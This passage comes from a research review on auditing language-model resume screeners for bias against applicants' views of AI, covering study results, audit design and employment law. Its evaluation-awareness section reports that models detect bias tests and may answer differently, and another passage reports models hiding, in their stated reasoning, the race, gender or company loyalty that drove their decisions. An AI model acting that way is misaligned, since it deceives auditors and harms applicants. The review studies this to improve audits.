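Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, studied that style in cover letters. Eleven models each wrote letters for 500 candidate-job pairs, and nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the evaluators scored the letter alone, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most favoured writer, received 0.45 points more than the average letter for the same candidate, and letters by Llama-3.1-8B, the least favoured, received 0.53 points less. When the application also included the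 CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points.

These effects are not directly comparable with the much larger self-preference of 82%, because the two studies measured different things. Xu and colleagues forced models to choose between a human text and a machine text about the same person, which makes even a slight preference look large. Pagan and colleagues had models score each letter separately and compared only machine-written letters, so they did not measure how much an applicant loses by writing her own.

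The top writer's advantage shrank by nearly three-quarters once the evaluators could see a CV, which shows how much the rest of an application matters. This supports the suspicion that the preference Mao and colleagues found would be weaker in a full application, but only by analogy. A screener could treat an opinion about AI as information about the applicant, which the style of a letter is not.

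Small effects can still change a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues split 50 candidates into a stronger and a weaker half and gave each half letters written by a different model. In the worst combination, about two more of the stronger candidates fell out of the top half than when the same model wrote every letter. Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in which each candidate entered twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a machine-written one. The machine-written version was 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation.

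Authorship can't directly explain the penalty for sceptics that Mao and colleagues found, because GPT-4o wrote every version. Five of the other six screeners also came from product lines that wouldn't obviously score GPT-4o's text higher, and those five penalised sceptics too.

Authorship could still matter indirectly, if GPT-4o wrote about scepticism in a style that screeners like less. Pagan and colleagues found that measurable features of the letters explained the scores almost as well as knowing which model had written them. The evaluators rewarded similarity to the job advertisement most, then ease of reading. A sentence about checking work by hand might score lower than one about efficiency because it is less like a typical advertisement. Using the same words in both versions, as in "more good than harm" and "more harm than good", largely prevents this.

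To test for an effect of authorship, an auditor can have several authors, including at least one person and two unrelated models, each write both the favourable and the critical version of every resume. The auditor then compares the two versions by the same author. If the critical version scores about 5 marks lower whoever wrote it, authorship is not the cause. If it scores 5 marks lower when GPT-4o wrote both versions but no lower when a person did, the cause is probably the way GPT-4o writes about scepticism.

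Comparing a human-written resume critical of AI with a machine-written one favourable to it would be a serious mistake, because a screener like GPT-4o prefers machine-written text, and that preference could produce a large gap on its own. Real resumes may well differ in this way, since people who distrust AI are probably less likely to have it write their applications.

### Do models favour confident wording on any subject?

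People who doubt something tend to hedge. They write that a tool "can be" unreliable or that they "would want to" check its work. A model might penalise these phrases in a paragraph about spreadsheets too.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) provides direct evidence that hedging lowers scores. It compares hedged and confident answers to interview questions on subjects such as multitasking or a standard computing concept. In one pair, the hedged answer begins "I think one of my strengths is problem-solving" and the confident one "My greatest strength is problem-solving". All seven models gave the confident answers higher average scores.

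| Model | Hedged answers | Confident answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | 2.83 | 3.24 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.25 | 2.80 | 0.55 |
| Command-R-plus-4B | 2.65 | 3.25 | 0.60 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 2.80 | 3.44 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.42 | 3.07 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4 | 2.86 | 3.89 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.44 | 3.74 | 1.30 |

Some of the difference may come from content. In the same pair, the hedged speaker enjoys "breaking down complex issues", while the confident one gives a more specific answer, breaking problems into smaller parts and applying "efficient algorithms". But other studies show effects in the same direction. Tripathi and colleagues found that rewriting a rejected answer to be more confident, elaborate or flattering often changed a model's choice, and Pagan and colleagues found that all nine evaluators gave higher scores to letters with more assertive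 vocabulary.

The evidence on positive wording is weaker. Nearly all the cover letters reached the top of the researchers' scale for positive wording, so the study couldn't test whether a more negative letter would have scored lower. Within that narrow range, all nine evaluators gave lower scores to letters that an automatic classifier rated as angrier or more emotionally neutral. A complaint about AI might therefore lose marks for its tone if it sounds slightly angry or flat.

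Wording could explain much of a penalty like the one Mao and colleagues found, especially in forced choices, where a small difference in tone can decide almost every comparison. It is unlikely to explain the whole penalty, because if the models simply rewarded confidence and praise, they should have preferred the applicant who trusted AI to the neutral one every time, and only three of the seven models clearly preferred her.

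To isolate the effect of hedging, an auditor can write each opinion both ways, for example "AI harms office work" and "I think AI may harm office work", with a matching pair in AI's favour. Separating the opinion from positive wording is harder, because praise for AI usually uses positive words and criticism negative ones. An applicant can also support AI by complaining about the alternative, or criticise it by praising people:

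| Opinion | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Favours AI | "AI does office work better than people do." | "People do office work worse than AI does." |
| Critical of AI | "People do office work better than AI does." | "AI does office work worse than people do." |

If only the wording matters, both sentences in the positive column will score higher than both in the negative column. If only the opinion matters, both sentences in the top row will score higher than both in the bottom row. A model that penalises any criticism of people would give its lowest score to "People do office work worse than AI does", even though that applicant favours AI.

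These sentences make a stronger claim than "AI does more harm than good" because they compare AI with people, and few applicants would write any of them on a resume. They are therefore more useful for finding the cause of a penalty than for estimating its size. The placebo lines about video calls also help find the cause, and their language is more natural.

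## Where can the audit mislead about screeners in use?

Most of the language-model audits described so far tested a model with a prompt that researchers wrote. An employer's screener uses a different prompt, often inside a product that rewrites the resume first and passes its results to a person. So a researcher can measure a model's preference accurately and still be wrong about what happens to applicants.

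### The rest of the prompt

A model's answer depends on everything in the prompt, not just the resume. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real IT resumes with names changed to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt also warned the model not to discriminate. With little else in the prompt, the gaps in acceptance rates were close to zero. The researchers then added a real company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. For Mistral Small 24B, a smaller open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11.

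These effects interact. When the three larger models had to reason before answering, Meta's company details no longer produced a measurable gap. The gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in the top 10%. An auditor who tested company details and reasoning, but not the stricter standard, would have missed it.

The stricter standard probably matters partly because it raises the threshold for accepting a candidate. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost every candidate under the top-10% rule, which left little room for a gap, so Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test. The effect of the company description is harder to explain. They suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused it, but gaps of a similar size remained after they deleted that language.

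The role the prompt assigns to the model can also affect the result. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, a male name, title and pronouns raised salary estimates in three of four models when the assigned role was an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it was a senior HR expert.

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning seems to matter much less. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models on applications for jobs, loans and emergency care that differed in the applicant's name. In the hiring test, two rewordings of the instruction changed the gap between Black and White applicants' ratings by at most 0.02 points on a five-point scale. The first analysis had suggested a change of 0.32 points, but only because the Black names were on weaker applications in that part of the experiment. An auditor who compares prompts therefore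 has to run all of them on the same resumes.

The best remedy is to use the employer's own prompt. If the employer won't share it, the auditor can vary the company description, the standard, the role and the answer format. Three company descriptions and two versions of each other element make 24 prompts, which is a practical number to run on a model. The auditor should test the combinations, because changing one element at a time would have missed the gap that returned under the top-10% rule. Reporting the range of results is also safer than reporting only the average, because the result for any one employer's prompt may differ from the average.

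### When the employer likes AI

Company descriptions could matter more for attitudes toward AI than for race, because many employers now advertise their enthusiasm for AI. Karvonen and Marks used descriptions of Meta, General Motors and Palantir, but they didn't vary the company's or the applicant's attitude toward AI. No one appears to have tested a resume screener while varying both.

Suppose an auditor tests the same resumes with three descriptions of the employer and gets these invented results:

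| Employer description in the prompt | AI-favourable versions accepted | AI-critical versions accepted | Callback gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 49% | +1 |
| "We use AI in everything we do." | 52% | 43% | +9 |
| "People make every important decision here." | 47% | 51% | −4 |

The model has almost no preference by itself, but it favours applicants who seem to share the employer's outlook. An audit that leaves out the company description would miss this bias, which would run in opposite directions at employers with opposite views of AI. The bias would come from matching applicants to the description, whereas an auditor of the bare model looks for a preference in the model itself. A human recruiter might reject the same applicants for not fitting the company's culture, and the employer could change the result by editing one sentence of the description.

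Naming an AI company as the employer may cause a separate problem. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The study did not test hiring decisions, but an auditor who names Anthropic as the employer and uses Claude as the screener could mistake a reaction to the company for a reaction to the applicant. An invented company avoids this, or the auditor can rotate several real ones.

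Asking the model to explain its decisions won't reliably reveal either kind of influence. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 resumes for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either one. Betley and colleagues also found that Claude models mostly failed to disclose the tilt toward Anthropic. A screener that marks down AI sceptics may attribute every rejection to the applicant's experience, so an auditor has to compare decisions.

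### Can a model recognise the test?

Two resumes that differ in only one sentence look like an experiment. If a model recognises the experiment and answers more carefully than it would in ordinary use, the audit will understate the bias. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could sort 746 transcripts of AI conversations and coding sessions into the two groups. Their scores mean that, given one test and one real transcript, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The transcripts were not about hiring, and the researchers asked the models directly, so the result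 shows that models can spot a test but not that they act differently when they do.

Vohra and Ravikiran provide the missing evidence on hiring. In one test, they showed each model four copies of the same application, each with a name signalling a different racial group, and asked it to rank them, allowing ties. In a separate session, they showed the model the request it had been given and asked what its purpose was. The table pools the results for their three subjects.

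| What the model received | Requests it described as a fairness or bias test |
|---|---|
| Four identical applications, names signalling different races | 89% |
| Four identical applications, differing only in a detail such as a hobby | 89% |
| Four applications of different quality, names signalling different races | 2% |
| One application | 0% |

The models' answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When they offered "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as one of five possible answers, the models chose it for 70% of the applications of different quality. They also chose it for 74% of similar sets in which race didn't vary. Listing that answer had suggested it to the models, so an auditor who checks for recognition should ask an open-ended question.

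The models tied every set of applications that differed only in signs of the applicant's race, and also every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The prompt allowed ties, and a tie is the sensible answer when candidates are otherwise identical. Because the models identified both kinds of set as tests equally often, the experiment can't show whether they hid a racial preference when tested or simply ranked equal candidates as equal.

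The same problem affects *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for financial help. The gap between racial groups was $36 when the requests were identical except for the name, and $121 when the requests also described different situations. The smaller gap could mean that models show less bias when a test is obvious, or just that they split money equally between identical requests.

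Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment found no significant racial difference in hiring rankings when the test was disguised. With 750 sets of applications, it could rule out a penalty for Black applicants larger than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four. This suggests that recognition of the test was not hiding a large racial bias in the five models studied. The result can't be assumed to apply to attitudes toward AI, because developers have worked on racial bias for years and may have paid far less attention to opinions about AI. A model that recognised an attitude audit could even favour the sceptic to compensate, if it inferred that the researcher was looking for pro-AI bias.

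Test-like wording can change models' answers, at least on a simpler task. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, had six open models choose pronouns for people with physical features such as a moustache. The models used "they" more and "he" less when the prompt mentioned gender or read like an exam question. But these were older models, and asking for "the gendered pronoun" instead of "the word" changes the task as well as hinting at what is being tested.

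For an attitude audit, the simplest precaution is to send each application in a separate request, since the models didn't spontaneously describe any single application as a fairness test. If the employer's screener compares candidates, the auditor can copy Vohra and Ravikiran's disguise. They put applications of four different quality levels in each set and rotated the names, so that every group appeared equally often at each level and in each position. No single set looked like an experiment, but the differences in quality cancelled out across all the sets. An auditor could rotate opinions about AI in the same way. The disguise makes the estimates less precise. With 150 sets, the estimate for Black applicants could have been off by about 0.11 places, and halving that margin took five times as many sets.

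Names from well-known audits might also reveal the test to a model. Articles about Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment have repeated "Emily" and "Lakisha" for two decades, and models have presumably been trained on many of them. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't check whether well-known audit names are easier to recognise. An attitude audit can use any ordinary names, because they don't signal the trait being tested.

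### Scores that change from one attempt to the next

Commercial products can be much less consistent than a model with its randomness switched off. In January and February 2026, Privacy International created ten identical job listings on each of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and ten candidates with the same CV. Each candidate applied to one listing. All ten then applied to the first listing, in case the software treated duplicates differently, and the researchers repeated the whole test for a second occupation. Scores for identical CVs varied on both platforms, and on Talenteria they varied enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection.

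Variation like this can make a single comparison uninformative. If an applicant submits two versions of her CV and the AI-friendly one scores higher, the difference may just be due to chance.

It also makes real gaps harder to detect. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, 45 went one way, 15 went the other, and the 3-point gap had a standard error of 0.8 points. Now suppose every resume is borderline, so the screener accepts it about half the time. About 500 pairs will be discordant by chance. If 265 go one way and 235 the other, the gap is still 3 points, but its standard error is 2.2 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

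Submitting each version ten times and averaging the answers would bring the standard error down to about 0.7 points. Using the same 20,000 requests to test 10,000 different resumes would be just as precise and would cover more kinds of applicant. The auditor should still resubmit a few resumes unchanged to measure how much of the disagreement between versions is noise.

### Can the screener judge applicants at all?

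A zero gap is reassuring only if the screener responds to what resumes contain. A screener that gives every resume 80 out of 100 will score AI enthusiasts and sceptics equally, but it will also give surgeons the same score as people with no medical training.

Some screeners may come close to this. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) audited eight AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, in the free versions that a hiring manager might use. In the first experiment, the platforms scored matched resumes under different names. In the second, they scored resumes that didn't suit the job or that contained manipulated keywords. Several models that had looked fairly unbiased in the first experiment failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience in the second, which Webster calls the "Illusion of Neutrality". The first experiment used only three basic resumes, so the study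 is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

Privacy International's result for AI-written CVs may have a similar cause. ChatGPT built those CVs from the language of the job description. They named no employers or universities, yet they outscored the human-written ones on both platforms. A screener that mainly checks for overlap with the job description would produce that result, but the platforms explained too little about their scoring for outsiders to be sure.

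A screener that only counts keywords will also show no gap between the "more good than harm" and "more harm than good" lines suggested earlier, whatever the employer thinks of AI. It may even reward a critic for mentioning AI.

Better models judge qualifications fairly well. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, started from 186 real job descriptions and had language models write a resume that met each job's requirements. They then removed some required qualifications, or added some that the employer preferred, so they knew which resume in each pair was stronger. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger one in 96% of pairs. Many of the nine models fell short of 95%, and accuracy was lowest when the two resumes were similar. Results changed little across three versions of the prompt.

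Castleman and colleagues point out that doing well on this test is necessary for a good screener but not sufficient. Real candidates seldom differ only by a list of missing qualifications, and a model might find a missing item without being able to judge the quality of someone's work. When candidates were equally qualified, the models often picked one even though they could have declined to choose, which means that something irrelevant had affected the decision.

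An auditor can test competence along with attitude by adding changes that ought to lower the score. In this invented example, two screeners show the same zero gap for attitude:

| Change to the resume | Screener A: change in acceptance rate | Screener B: change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of AI changed from favourable to critical | 0 points | 0 points |
| A required qualification removed | −35 points | −1 point |
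| Opinion replaced by "I have never worked with invoices" | −20 points | 0 points |

Screener A detects a missing qualification and reads the line where the opinion appears, so its zero effect is good evidence that the opinion doesn't matter. Screener B's zero effect isn't evidence either way. The last row is needed because a screener might check the list of qualifications and ignore the summary.

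These controls use large differences, so they don't show that the audit could detect a small one. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether their analysis could detect small differences by planting racial differences of known size in their data on emergency patients. They estimated a planted difference of 0.50 places as 0.48, one of 0.25 as 0.19, and one of 0.10 as 0.08, though the last estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. An auditor who reports no gap should say how large a gap the same analysis would have found.

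### What happens before the model reads the resume

A screening product may not show the model the resume as the applicant wrote it. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes a common kind of preparation, in which a program called a parser removes personal details, puts the resume into a standard format and extracts a list of skills. If the format has fields for skills and jobs but not opinions, the sentence about AI may disappear. The model could then have a strong bias against sceptics that never affects the applicants this product screens. But a club membership might remain in a field for activities, so the same product could ignore an applicant's stated opinion and still penalise her for belonging to the AI Sceptics' Club.

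In other products, one model summarises the resume, and then the same model or another judges the summary. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) analysed nearly a million model-written summaries of 1,073 resumes, under names that signalled different races and genders. The names subtly changed how the summaries framed the candidates, which made later hiring decisions less stable. An opinion about AI could have a larger effect, because it is part of the content being summarised. If the summary turns "I check AI's work by hand" into "reluctant to adopt new tools", the judging model will assess the applicant on an attitude they never expressed. An auditor who gave the original resume directly to the judging model would miss this.

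Filters can also reject applicants before any scoring. Talenteria offers "knockout" questions, which automatically reject anyone who gives a wrong answer. An employer who asks "Are you happy to use AI every day?" could exclude most sceptics, and the audit of the scoring model would still find no gap.

To catch these effects, the auditor has to submit complete applications through the product and record what comes out, as Privacy International did. If the product doesn't react to the invoice line from the table above, it has probably dropped the summary. Testing the model separately helps locate the cause. If the model alone penalises sceptics and the product doesn't, the parser is a likely reason, and a software update could expose sceptics to the penalty. Vendors can also replace the model, and the racial gap Gao and colleagues measured changed direction between model generations, so the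 results need a date and a product version.

### Do human reviewers correct the screener?

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision. In a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. If reviewers judged candidates independently of the screener, they could undo some of its bias, and an audit of the screener alone would overstate the harm.

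The best evidence suggests that people mostly follow an AI screener's recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations, in 1,526 rounds. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five resumes and pick three people to interview. The researchers planned four rounds for each participant: one without AI recommendations, one with neutral recommendations, and two with recommendations biased towards White or non-White candidates, once moderately and once extremely.

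Without AI recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants chose that group up to 90% of the time. They followed biases that ran against common stereotypes as well as those that matched them, so they weren't merely acting on views they already held. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed them.

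The set-up probably made people more willing to follow the AI than they would be at work. The researchers had matched the candidates in quality, which left little else to base a choice on, and nobody had to work with the person they picked. When one applicant is clearly better than the others, a recruiter may overrule the software. Recruiters could also respond differently to an applicant's opinions about AI than to race. A recruiter who distrusts AI might deliberately pick a fellow sceptic whom the software had marked down, while one who depends on AI might penalise the sceptic further.

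Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand helped somewhat, making participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype. But training can't help a reviewer who sees only the applicants that the screener recommended. To measure the effect of review, an auditor could give recruiters the same matched applications with the real screener's scores, with neutral scores and with no scores. That experiment is slower and more expensive than auditing a model, and it takes up recruiters' time.

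### One vendor, many employers

An average over many jobs can hide bias in some of them. Bommasani and colleagues found this in the records of pymetrics, a vendor whose algorithms scored applicants for 156 employers. The algorithms used the results of online games that measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. They weren't language models and didn't read resumes, so the size of the disparities is weak evidence about LLM resume screeners, but averaging over jobs could hide bias in those screeners too.

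Across all jobs, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones. The first rate is 90% of the second, and the US rule of thumb treats a ratio under 80% as a concern. But the ratio was under 80% in 10.6% of individual positions, which received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

Testing hundreds of positions creates the opposite risk, since some will fail by chance. Before the researchers corrected for this, 17.6% of positions appeared to have an adverse impact on Black applicants. An attitude audit needs the same correction if it reports results job by job. However, the auditor can run as many pairs as each job needs, while hiring records are limited to the people who applied.

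When employers share a vendor, the harm can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Among pymetrics applicants who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in Kline and colleagues' field experiment, in which applications went to 108 companies with no common screener. In a simulation, a pymetrics applicant had to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough with independent decisions.

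A callback gap doesn't show whether the same applicants lose out at every employer. In the example of 1,000 pairs, the screener accepted 45 applicants only with the AI-favourable line. Suppose all 1,000 applicants are sceptics who each apply to ten employers. If the employers use unrelated screeners with the same 3-point gap, a different group of about 45 will lose out at each employer, and almost nobody will lose out at all ten. If all ten use the same screener and prompt for similar jobs, the gap is still 3 points, but the same 45 people could lose all ten interviews because of one sentence.

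An auditor who tests several screeners on the same resumes can count how often they reject the same sceptics. If two products each reject 45 sceptics whom they would have accepted as enthusiasts, and 40 of them are the same people, applying through the second product would help few of the sceptics the first one rejected. Products with different brand names may well overlap this much if they send resumes to the same underlying model.

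## When would a preference about AI attitudes be unfair or unlawful?

An audit can show whether an applicant's opinion of AI changes a screener's decision, but not whether the screener should have ignored that opinion, which depends on the job and on the law where the employer is hiring.

### When is an opinion about AI relevant to a job?

An opinion about AI is relevant if it helps predict how well someone would do the work, beyond what the rest of the application shows. Someone who thinks AI is harmful may avoid the firm's AI tools, and someone who trusts AI may not check its output. An employer whose staff spend all day using or checking AI has a reason to care about both risks.

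But a general opinion about AI predicts behaviour poorly. A person can believe that AI will be bad for society and still use it well at work. In the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, some participants followed the AI's recommendations despite thinking them poor. Opinions are also easy to fake. Once applicants learn that screeners reward enthusiasm, sceptics can write an enthusiastic line too, and the line no longer predicts anything. An employer can usually learn more by checking the behaviour itself.

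| Job | How an opinion about AI could matter | What the employer could check instead |
|---|---|---|
| Chef | Hardly at all, unless the kitchen uses AI to plan menus or order stock | Willingness to use the ordering software |
| AI product manager | Someone who thinks the product does harm may not want to build or promote it | Past products, and whether she supports this one |
| Clinical safety reviewer | Too much trust could let a dangerous error through, and blanket distrust could block a useful tool | A sample review with planted errors |

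Penalising a chef for scepticism about AI is hard to defend, yet in the audit by Mao and colleagues, GPT-4o's preference was in broadly the same direction for chefs as for other jobs.

An applicant's attitude toward AI is most plausibly relevant for the AI product manager, who has to persuade customers and colleagues that the product is worth having. But an applicant can criticise AI in general without objecting to this product, and a manager who knows how AI systems fail may build a better product.

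A clinical safety reviewer looks for how a medical tool could hurt patients before a hospital relies on it. Some scepticism is probably an advantage in that job, so a screener that favours AI enthusiasts for every job could pick the worse candidate. An employer who rewarded every sceptic would make a similar mistake, because some sceptics would reject any AI tool without assessing it.

### Is an opinion about AI protected in the United States?

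A private employer in the United States can generally reject an applicant for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal laws cover disability, genetic information and age for people 40 and over. None of these laws lists opinions about technology, and the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech restricts the government, not private employers.

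Federal law is most likely to protect an attitude toward AI as a religious belief. According to *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* (Mollman, 2026), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, interprets the law as covering sincerely held ethical and moral beliefs as well as traditional religion. An employer must accommodate a religious practice unless doing so would cause undue hardship. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), undue hardship has meant substantial extra costs for the particular business.

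Two workers are known to have obtained such accommodations over AI in 2026. Erin Maus, a Unitarian Universalist software engineer in North Carolina, raised religious, environmental and ethical objections, and her employer accommodated her in May. In September the University of Kentucky excused David Durman, a research administrator and humanist, from personally using AI. He objects mainly to generative AI, which he thinks takes over people's thinking, not to tools such as autocorrect. He may still have to attend meetings that involve AI and work with colleagues who use it.

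Neither case sets a precedent, because the employers agreed to the requests and no court had to decide (Nugent, 2026, *The right to not use AI at work*). Both people also already had jobs. For applicants, the closest authority is *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that an employer may not reject someone to avoid accommodating a religious practice. An applicant who wrote "My faith does not allow me to use generative AI" could therefore have a claim. The office coordinator who writes that AI does more harm than good in office work probably couldn't, because her judgement is practical, with no stated moral or religious basis.

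State laws on political activity reach further, but many of them don't cover hiring. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Laws Protecting Private Employees' Speech and Political Activity Against Employer Retaliation* lists California, Colorado, Connecticut and other places as protecting a fairly broad range of speech. But Connecticut's statute is about disciplining and firing employees, so it is little use to applicants. New York's Labor Law covers refusals to hire, but it defines political activity as running for office, campaigning for a candidate, or raising funds for a candidate, party or political advocacy group. Raising money for a group that campaigns to pause AI might therefore qualify, but other volunteering for the group normally would not.

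California law is less clear. Section 1101 of the state's Labor Code bars employers from making rules that control employees' political activities. Courts have read "political activity" to include non-partisan causes, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *The Perils Of Politics In The California Workplace*, so it could cover activism about AI. But SHRM notes that political views are not a protected category in the state's discrimination law, so an opinion alone on a resume has weaker protection than membership of a campaign.

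### The British and European tests

In Britain, a belief about AI could qualify for protection if it were deep enough. Section 10 of the *Equality Act 2010* protects "any religious or philosophical belief", and also the lack of one. The test comes from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), in which the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a belief in man-made climate change, with the moral duties that follow from it, could be a philosophical belief. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Grainger case* (2010) discusses the judgment. A belief must:

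1. be genuinely held;
2. be a belief, and not an opinion based on the information now available;
3. concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour;
4. be cogent, serious, cohesive and important;
5. be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and the rights of others.

Most opinions about AI would fail the requirement that a view be more than an opinion based on current information. For example, the view that AI tools make too many mistakes depends on how good the tools are this year. Someone who organised her life around the conviction that people should never hand moral decisions to machines would have a much better case, because that conviction doesn't depend on how well the tools perform.

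Earlier decisions fit this distinction. Brightmine's *Equality Act 2010* includes ethical veganism and humanism among the beliefs that courts and tribunals have considered, and a tribunal accepted ethical veganism in 2020. But Local Government Lawyer's *Fear of catching Covid-19 not a philosophical belief* reported that a tribunal refused to treat that fear as a philosophical belief. A fear of losing one's job to AI might fail for similar reasons. No British court or tribunal appears to have ruled on a belief about AI, and Cintra's *The AI Conscientious Objector* treats the question as open.

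If such a belief qualified, an employer might not be able to defend rejecting someone for it. In November 2026 the Court of Appeal decided *Ngole v Touchstone Leeds*. A mental health charity had refused a job to a Christian because of his beliefs about homosexuality and same-sex marriage. The court held, by two to one, that this was direct discrimination and that the employer could not justify it. Administrative Court Blog's *Can Direct Belief Discrimination be Justified?* (2026) argues that the decision conflicts with *Page* (2021) and *Higgs* (2025), in which the same court let employers justify their response to an objectionable way of expressing a belief. The court refused the charity permission to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Christianity Daily's *UK Court Rules Mental Health Charity Unlawfully Discriminated Against Christian Social Worker* (2026).

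The conflict matters for resumes because writing down a belief is a way of expressing it. If *Ngole* prevails, an employer who rejected an applicant for a protected belief about AI could not win by showing that the belief was relevant to the job, unless a narrow statutory exception applied. By contrast, a rule that employees must use the firm's AI tools applies to everyone, so a challenge to it would normally be for indirect discrimination, which an employer can justify.

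EU law gives views on AI less protection. Directive 2000/78 bans discrimination in recruitment on grounds of religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. In *L.F. v SCRL* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that "religion or belief" covers religious, philosophical and spiritual beliefs but not political, trade union, artistic or other convictions and preferences. The directive might therefore protect a moral philosophy that rules out using AI, but it would not protect political opposition to AI. Member states can go further, as France and Belgium do by also protecting political opinions. The Court of Justice does not appear to have decided a case about attitudes to AI.

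### How a penalty for scepticism could become sex discrimination

A penalty for an unprotected opinion can still be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group, even if the employer did not intend that effect. US law calls this disparate impact, and British and EU law call it indirect discrimination.

Men and women differ in their views on AI. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 22% of American men and 12% of American women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Among AI experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected this. The gap among experts suggests that a lack of AI skill doesn't fully explain women's lower optimism, so a screener that treated their doubts as a sign of low skill would often be wrong.

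The effect on women depends on the size of the penalty and on how many more women than men express the view:

gap between men and women = penalty for scepticism × (share of women who express it − share of men who express it)

Suppose that in a hypothetical applicant pool, 40% of women and 20% of men write something sceptical about AI, and the two groups are otherwise alike. The screener accepts 30% of sceptics and 50% of everyone else, regardless of sex.

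| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sceptics accepted | 120 of 400 | 60 of 200 |
| Others accepted | 300 of 600 | 400 of 800 |
| Acceptance rate | 42% | 46% |

A penalty of 20 percentage points for scepticism produces a gap of 4 points between men's and women's acceptance rates. The women's rate is 91% of the men's, well above the 80% threshold for concern under the US rule of thumb. With these shares, the ratio would fall to 80% if the screener accepted only about 8% of sceptics. The 3-point penalty in the earlier example of 1,000 pairs would produce a gap of just 0.6 points.

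Indirect discrimination through attitudes is therefore likely to be small unless the penalty is severe or the groups differ a great deal. It could still matter in law, because under federal guidelines a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. With 10,000 applicants of each sex, a 4-point difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Real applicants seldom mention their opinions of AI, which would shrink the gap further. However, a screener that infers scepticism from other details could affect more of them.

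The direction is harder to predict for age and religion. A penalty that mainly hurt younger sceptics would not break federal age law, which protects only people aged 40 and over. Mollman reports that Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026 argued that AI should remain subordinate to human judgement. If many Catholics adopted that view and wrote about it, a screener that penalised remarks about human oversight could disadvantage them, but this is speculation.

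Job relevance becomes a legal question once a plaintiff has shown a disparity. Under Title VII, the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In Britain and the EU, it must show that the practice is a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim. An employer would struggle to meet either standard if it marked down chefs for being sceptical about AI. It would have a better argument for marking down the AI product manager, but would have to explain why it relied on her opinion when it could have looked at her work. US age discrimination law is more lenient and requires only that the practice be based on a reasonable factor other than age.

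Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the EEOC told its staff in September 2025 to close all disparate-impact investigations. American workers can still sue, but they now have to bring most of these cases themselves.

### What current rules make auditors measure

New York City's Local Law 144 has the most specific requirements for auditing hiring software, and none of them concerns opinions. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

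impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

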